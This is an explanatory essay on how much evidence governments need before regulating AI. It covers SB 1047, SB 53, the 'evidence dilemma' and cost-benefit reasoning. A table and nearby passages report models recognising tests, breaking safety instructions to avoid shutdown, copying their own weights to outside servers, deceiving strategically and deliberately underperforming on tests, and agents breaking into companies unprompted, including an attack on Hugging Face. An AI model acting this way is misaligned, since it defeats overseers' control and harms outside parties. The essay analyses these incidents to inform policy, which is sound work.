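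Lawsuits also show only the harms. A family may sue after a suicide, but no court hears about someone whom a chatbot talked out of it. If companies respond to the new laws by cutting off every conversation about despair, some people could lose help they would have used.

The objection is weaker against rules on what a chatbot may say. Encouraging a child to self-harm is bad even if it doesn't change national statistics, and a chat log is enough to prove it happened. New York's ban on chatbots that claim to have feelings or a real relationship with a child also has some experimental support, since Kirk and colleagues found that similar behaviour increased attachment in adults. However, the policy analyst Justine Gluck points out in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the law's categories are vague or undefined.

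Time limits and blanket bans are harder to justify from individual cases because they also restrict harmless use. Whether they are justified depends on how much damage an ordinary user suffers, so legislators need population data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. With a diffuse harm, waiting lets the damage continue but rarely makes it too late to act. For example, a city can ban AI in half its schools this year and extend or drop the ban when the test scores arrive.

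## How much evidence should be required for a catastrophe that has not happened?

A speculative harm is one that people infer from theory, models or tests but that has not occurred at the scale they fear. For frontier AI, the worst examples are an engineered plague and a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A government that waits for better data on a diffuse harm can usually still act later, but after a catastrophe it may be too late. Researchers therefore disagree about the evidentiary standard, or how strong the evidence must be to justify a given restriction.

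### The case for a high standard

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt anything "highly committal". They made this request a few days before Governor Gavin Newsom decided, in late September 2024, whether to sign SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. They feared that a major law would do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks. They also wanted researchers to measure AI's marginal risk.

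They still wanted governments to act. They expected much riskier models soon and wanted more transparency, more research and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with monitoring after release. But they did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard of evidence should be, the two things a legislator would most need to know.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 people who signed the article, takes a harder line in a book with Sayash Kapoor. According to Casper and colleagues, he and Kapoor dismiss probability estimates, reject the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious danger before it is proved, and advise governments not to act on speculative estimates. They are right that nobody can calibrate such estimates. A weather forecaster can check a 70% chance of rain against thousands of past days, but there is no such record for human extinction.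 Even without an estimate, though, a government still has to choose whether to restrict AI, and either choice assumes something about whether the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

### Why did Newsom veto SB 1047?

SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

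Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed the bill. In an open letter that Casper and colleagues quote, they told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, writing that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

In his veto message, Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he does not seem to have been demanding proof first. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could make the public feel safer than it was.

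A year later he signed SB 53. This law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of danger. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it omits that bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The evidence had also grown since the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, noted that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that OpenAI expected its models to be able to help novices create known biological threats soon. It also noted that several companies' models had shown signs of strategic deception. This evidence probably made it easier to pass some kind of law, but the lighter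 duties better explain Newsom's signature. If the new evidence had been decisive, the ban on dangerous releases would probably have come back too.

### What counts as evidence?

Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both the California report and the 2024 article, and four of his co-authors also worked on both. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues accept as evidence not only observed harm but also theory, computer models, simulations, attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies.

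The report's best example is climate change. ExxonMobil's own researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. A government that accepted only observed damage as evidence would have ignored good forecasts for decades. The report's other lesson from this case is that outsiders should check companies' claims about risk, since companies may know more than they admit.

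The report says that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who most fear AI's extreme risks are right, but it doesn't say that those risks are real. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a later *Science* article, also led by Bommasani, on how policymakers can start collecting better evidence now. The high standard of evidence from 2024 therefore seems a weaker reason to wait than it did when SB 1047's opponents were asking for a veto.

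### How a high standard can hide a risk

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is easier to detect a model insulting an ethnic group than to detect subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group.

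Casper and colleagues cite standard legal advice that companies should avoid putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court. This advice would discourage documents like OpenAI's list of the warnings it missed in 2026. A regulator who waits for documented danger gives companies another reason not to document it.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is unfair to some sceptics. By the 1950s researchers had strong data linking smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies denied it. Nobody has comparable data showing that AI will escape human control, so someone who doubts that it will is not denying evidence as the companies did.

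Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by prohibiting a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

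The distinction between process and substantive rules also matters for computing thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in American and European rules. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but argue that a badly set threshold in a process rule only makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. In a substantive rule, the same mistake could keep a harmless model off the market. This is a good reason for SB 53 to keep a computing threshold, even though critics of SB 1047 had made the threshold one of their main objections.

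### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs, gave its own version of the dilemma, with more emphasis on the danger that clear evidence will come too late. The panel says evidence lags because developers choose most of the test results that governments see, the best models now score almost perfectly on many tests, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends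 harder tests in realistic settings, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is surely true, but science can't give such a guarantee for genetic engineering either. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how much a government should be willing to give up for more safety.

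### What would 300 safe releases prove?

The fact that companies have released many models without a catastrophe can prove little, although people commonly cite it in reply to warnings. A short calculation shows this, even on generous assumptions.

Suppose that each release is an independent trial with the same chance *p* of disaster. The chance that *n* releases in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

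(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 releases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true risk were 1%, the next 100 releases would have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million safe releases.

The 1% is only an upper bound, and the true risk could be zero. A campaigner who quotes 1% as an estimate has misread the calculation.

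Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine safe flights are consistent with a risk as high as 28% per flight. (The 3/*n* shortcut slightly overstates this limit for so few trials.) The whole shuttle fleet had flown safely 24 times by then, which is still consistent with a risk as high as 12%.

AI releases also break the assumptions behind the formula:

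- **The risk changes.** Each shuttle flight used much the same machine, but developers make each new model more capable than the last. A hundred safe releases of models that could not plan a cyberattack reveal very little about one that can.
- **The trials are not independent.** Companies use similar training methods, so one hidden flaw could affect many models at once.
- **Nobody knows when a trial is over.** A shuttle either lands or doesn't. A model that has caused no disaster after six months may still cause one after someone connects it to new tools.
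- **The record contains more than passes and failures.** The 2026 breaches were not catastrophes, so the formula would count them as safe trials, although they show that safeguards failed.

The first three problems make a clean record weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. The last one can make it weaker or stronger, since close study of a failure may reveal a defect that developers can fix.

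### When does a restriction pay?

Suppose that a restriction costs *C* and completely prevents a harm *H*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. The restriction is therefore worth its cost when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, i.e. when:

*p* > *C*/*H*

For example, a restriction that costs $10 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion harm is worth its cost if the harm is more than 0.1% likely. If the restriction would work only half the time, the harm must be more than 0.2% likely. (These figures are invented.)

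This gives a fairly sensible standard of evidence. A light reporting duty needs only modest evidence, while a ban on training larger models needs much more. Bommasani and colleagues similarly reserve the high standard for "highly committal" policy, but they leave out that less evidence should be required when the possible harm is larger.

Now suppose the government can also wait a year, after which researchers will know for certain whether the danger is real. If it is real, there is a chance *q* that the harm strikes during that year. Otherwise the government imposes the restriction in time. The expected cost of waiting is:

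*p* × [*q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *C*]

With the same costs as before and a 1% chance that the danger is real, restricting now costs $10 billion. The cost of waiting depends on *q*:

| Chance that a real danger strikes during the wait | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0.1 billion | Wait |
| 5% | $5.1 billion | Wait |
| 20% | $20.1 billion | Restrict now |
| 100% | $100 billion | Restrict now |

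The two choices lead to the same loss when *q* is about 10%. In the last row, the evidence arrives only when the catastrophe happens, so waiting for it leads to the same loss as never acting.

These figures assume that the harm is irreversible. If it builds up at $100 billion a year and stops as soon as the government acts, waiting a year has an expected cost of only $1.1 billion, even if the damage is certain to begin immediately. A government should then usually wait, provided it uses the year to find out more.

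Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A ban may create an agency and companies that benefit from keeping it, or delay a medicine until it is too late for some patients. The evidence dilemma therefore includes the risk of restricting too early, which makes a temporary restriction easier to justify than a permanent one.

The formula fails when people put an enormous value on *H*. If human extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, *C*/*H* is almost zero, and even a wild guess would justify almost any restriction. A guess that advanced AI will prevent extinction by stopping a pandemic would justify the opposite policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism suggests a safeguard, which is to use a probability only when there is some reason to believe it, such as a known mechanism or a test in which part of the danger has appeared.

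### Is the danger as predictable as a nuclear explosion?

Bommasani and colleagues defend the use of prediction by arguing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

This is true now, but it was less obvious before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Scientists at Los Alamos bet on how powerful the explosion would be, and their guesses ranged from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was around 20,000 tons. Since then physicists have learned from the ruins of two cities and hundreds of test explosions, and the doctors who modelled an attack on Boston used what they had learned. Even so, the hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 was far more powerful than expected.

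The comparison also covers only the effects of using the bomb. Physics can't predict whether a war will start. The experts behind the anticipatory ban on blinding lasers similarly knew what a beam does to a retina but had to guess how armies would use the lasers.

With loss of control over AI, experts dispute the mechanism as well as the probability. Bengio and colleagues name much the same three conditions that the UN panel later applied to the Hugging Face attack: ability, tendency and a setting that gives the system enough access. By the end of 2026 researchers had observed parts of the danger, but not a lasting loss of control:

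| Part of the danger | Observed | Not observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising tests | Models can often distinguish a test from real use | A model that hides a catastrophic ability until its release and then uses it |
| Resisting shutdown | Models have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid it | A model that defeats a determined effort to shut it down in the real world |
| Copying itself | In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers | A model that survives on its own on outside computers for a long time |
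| Attacking outsiders | Agents broke into real companies in 2026 without instructions to do so | Agents that keep control of essential infrastructure |
| All of these together | Some combinations, for short periods | A lasting loss of control |

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not combine these abilities reliably enough to pose a risk of people losing control of them. But their evidence ended in December 2025, before hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in an attack on another company. Their conclusion is now out of date, although the attack doesn't prove that a lasting loss of control is near.

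The main dispute is now whether the behaviour in the middle column will develop into the behaviour on the right. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable models are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in their training. But Anthropic's newer models caused serious harm less often than Mythos 5 in the same exercise, so greater ability does not always make this behaviour worse. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say how today's abilities and tendencies will scale. A physicist who knows a bomb's design can calculate roughly what a larger one will do, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

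An engineered plague is a different case, because people already know that diseases can kill millions. They don't know how much AI would help someone engineer one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. Tests can narrow that uncertainty, but testing a current model can't settle how a much more capable one will behave.

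### Reporting now, limits later

Both sides of the debate support more reporting. Casper and colleagues list 15 duties and powers that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, records of computing power and a way to compare developers' safety documents in court. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States had adopted one each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

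Developers may complain about the burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also argue that if reporting leads to stricter rules, it will be because the reports persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good answer, though a developer that expects stricter rules may still write its reports as blandly as the law allows.

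Deciding how to respond to the reports is harder. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a dangerous ability or a proven harm, to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on what to do if it appears. Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that METR and others had already developed, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. The thresholds that led Anthropic to add biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 work this way.

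A conditional restriction suits the calculation above because it delays most of the burden until the evidence has improved. It also requires sceptics and worriers to say what would change their minds. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy should expect no burden from a limit that applies only after independent testers find a model evading shutdown.

But so far the companies have written most of the conditions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers define their own risk thresholds, with no standardised evaluation or outside verification. A company can change a threshold as its model approaches it, which is also when a delay would cost the most money. A legislature could prevent this by specifying in law which test result triggers which response, and by requiring someone other than the developer to run the test.

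People would first have to agree on which finding should trigger restrictions. Casper and colleagues call the milestones in Bommasani's 2024 article "unworkably vague". Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge when the risk that a model will undermine control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards. They warn that even with an agreed threshold, a model might cross it unnoticed because several abilities combined in unexpected ways.

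The trigger may also come too late. Google has tried to prevent this by setting an early-warning level below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning level in 2025, and Google thought a version from the next few months might reach the threshold. Such a margin helps if abilities improve gradually and tests capture models' full abilities, but much less if a model jumps past both levels at once, or recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

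Many triggers also apply too late. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, and most companies' safeguards are strictest when a model reaches customers. But OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. A limit that begins at release would not have covered it, so at least some conditions have to apply during training and internal testing.
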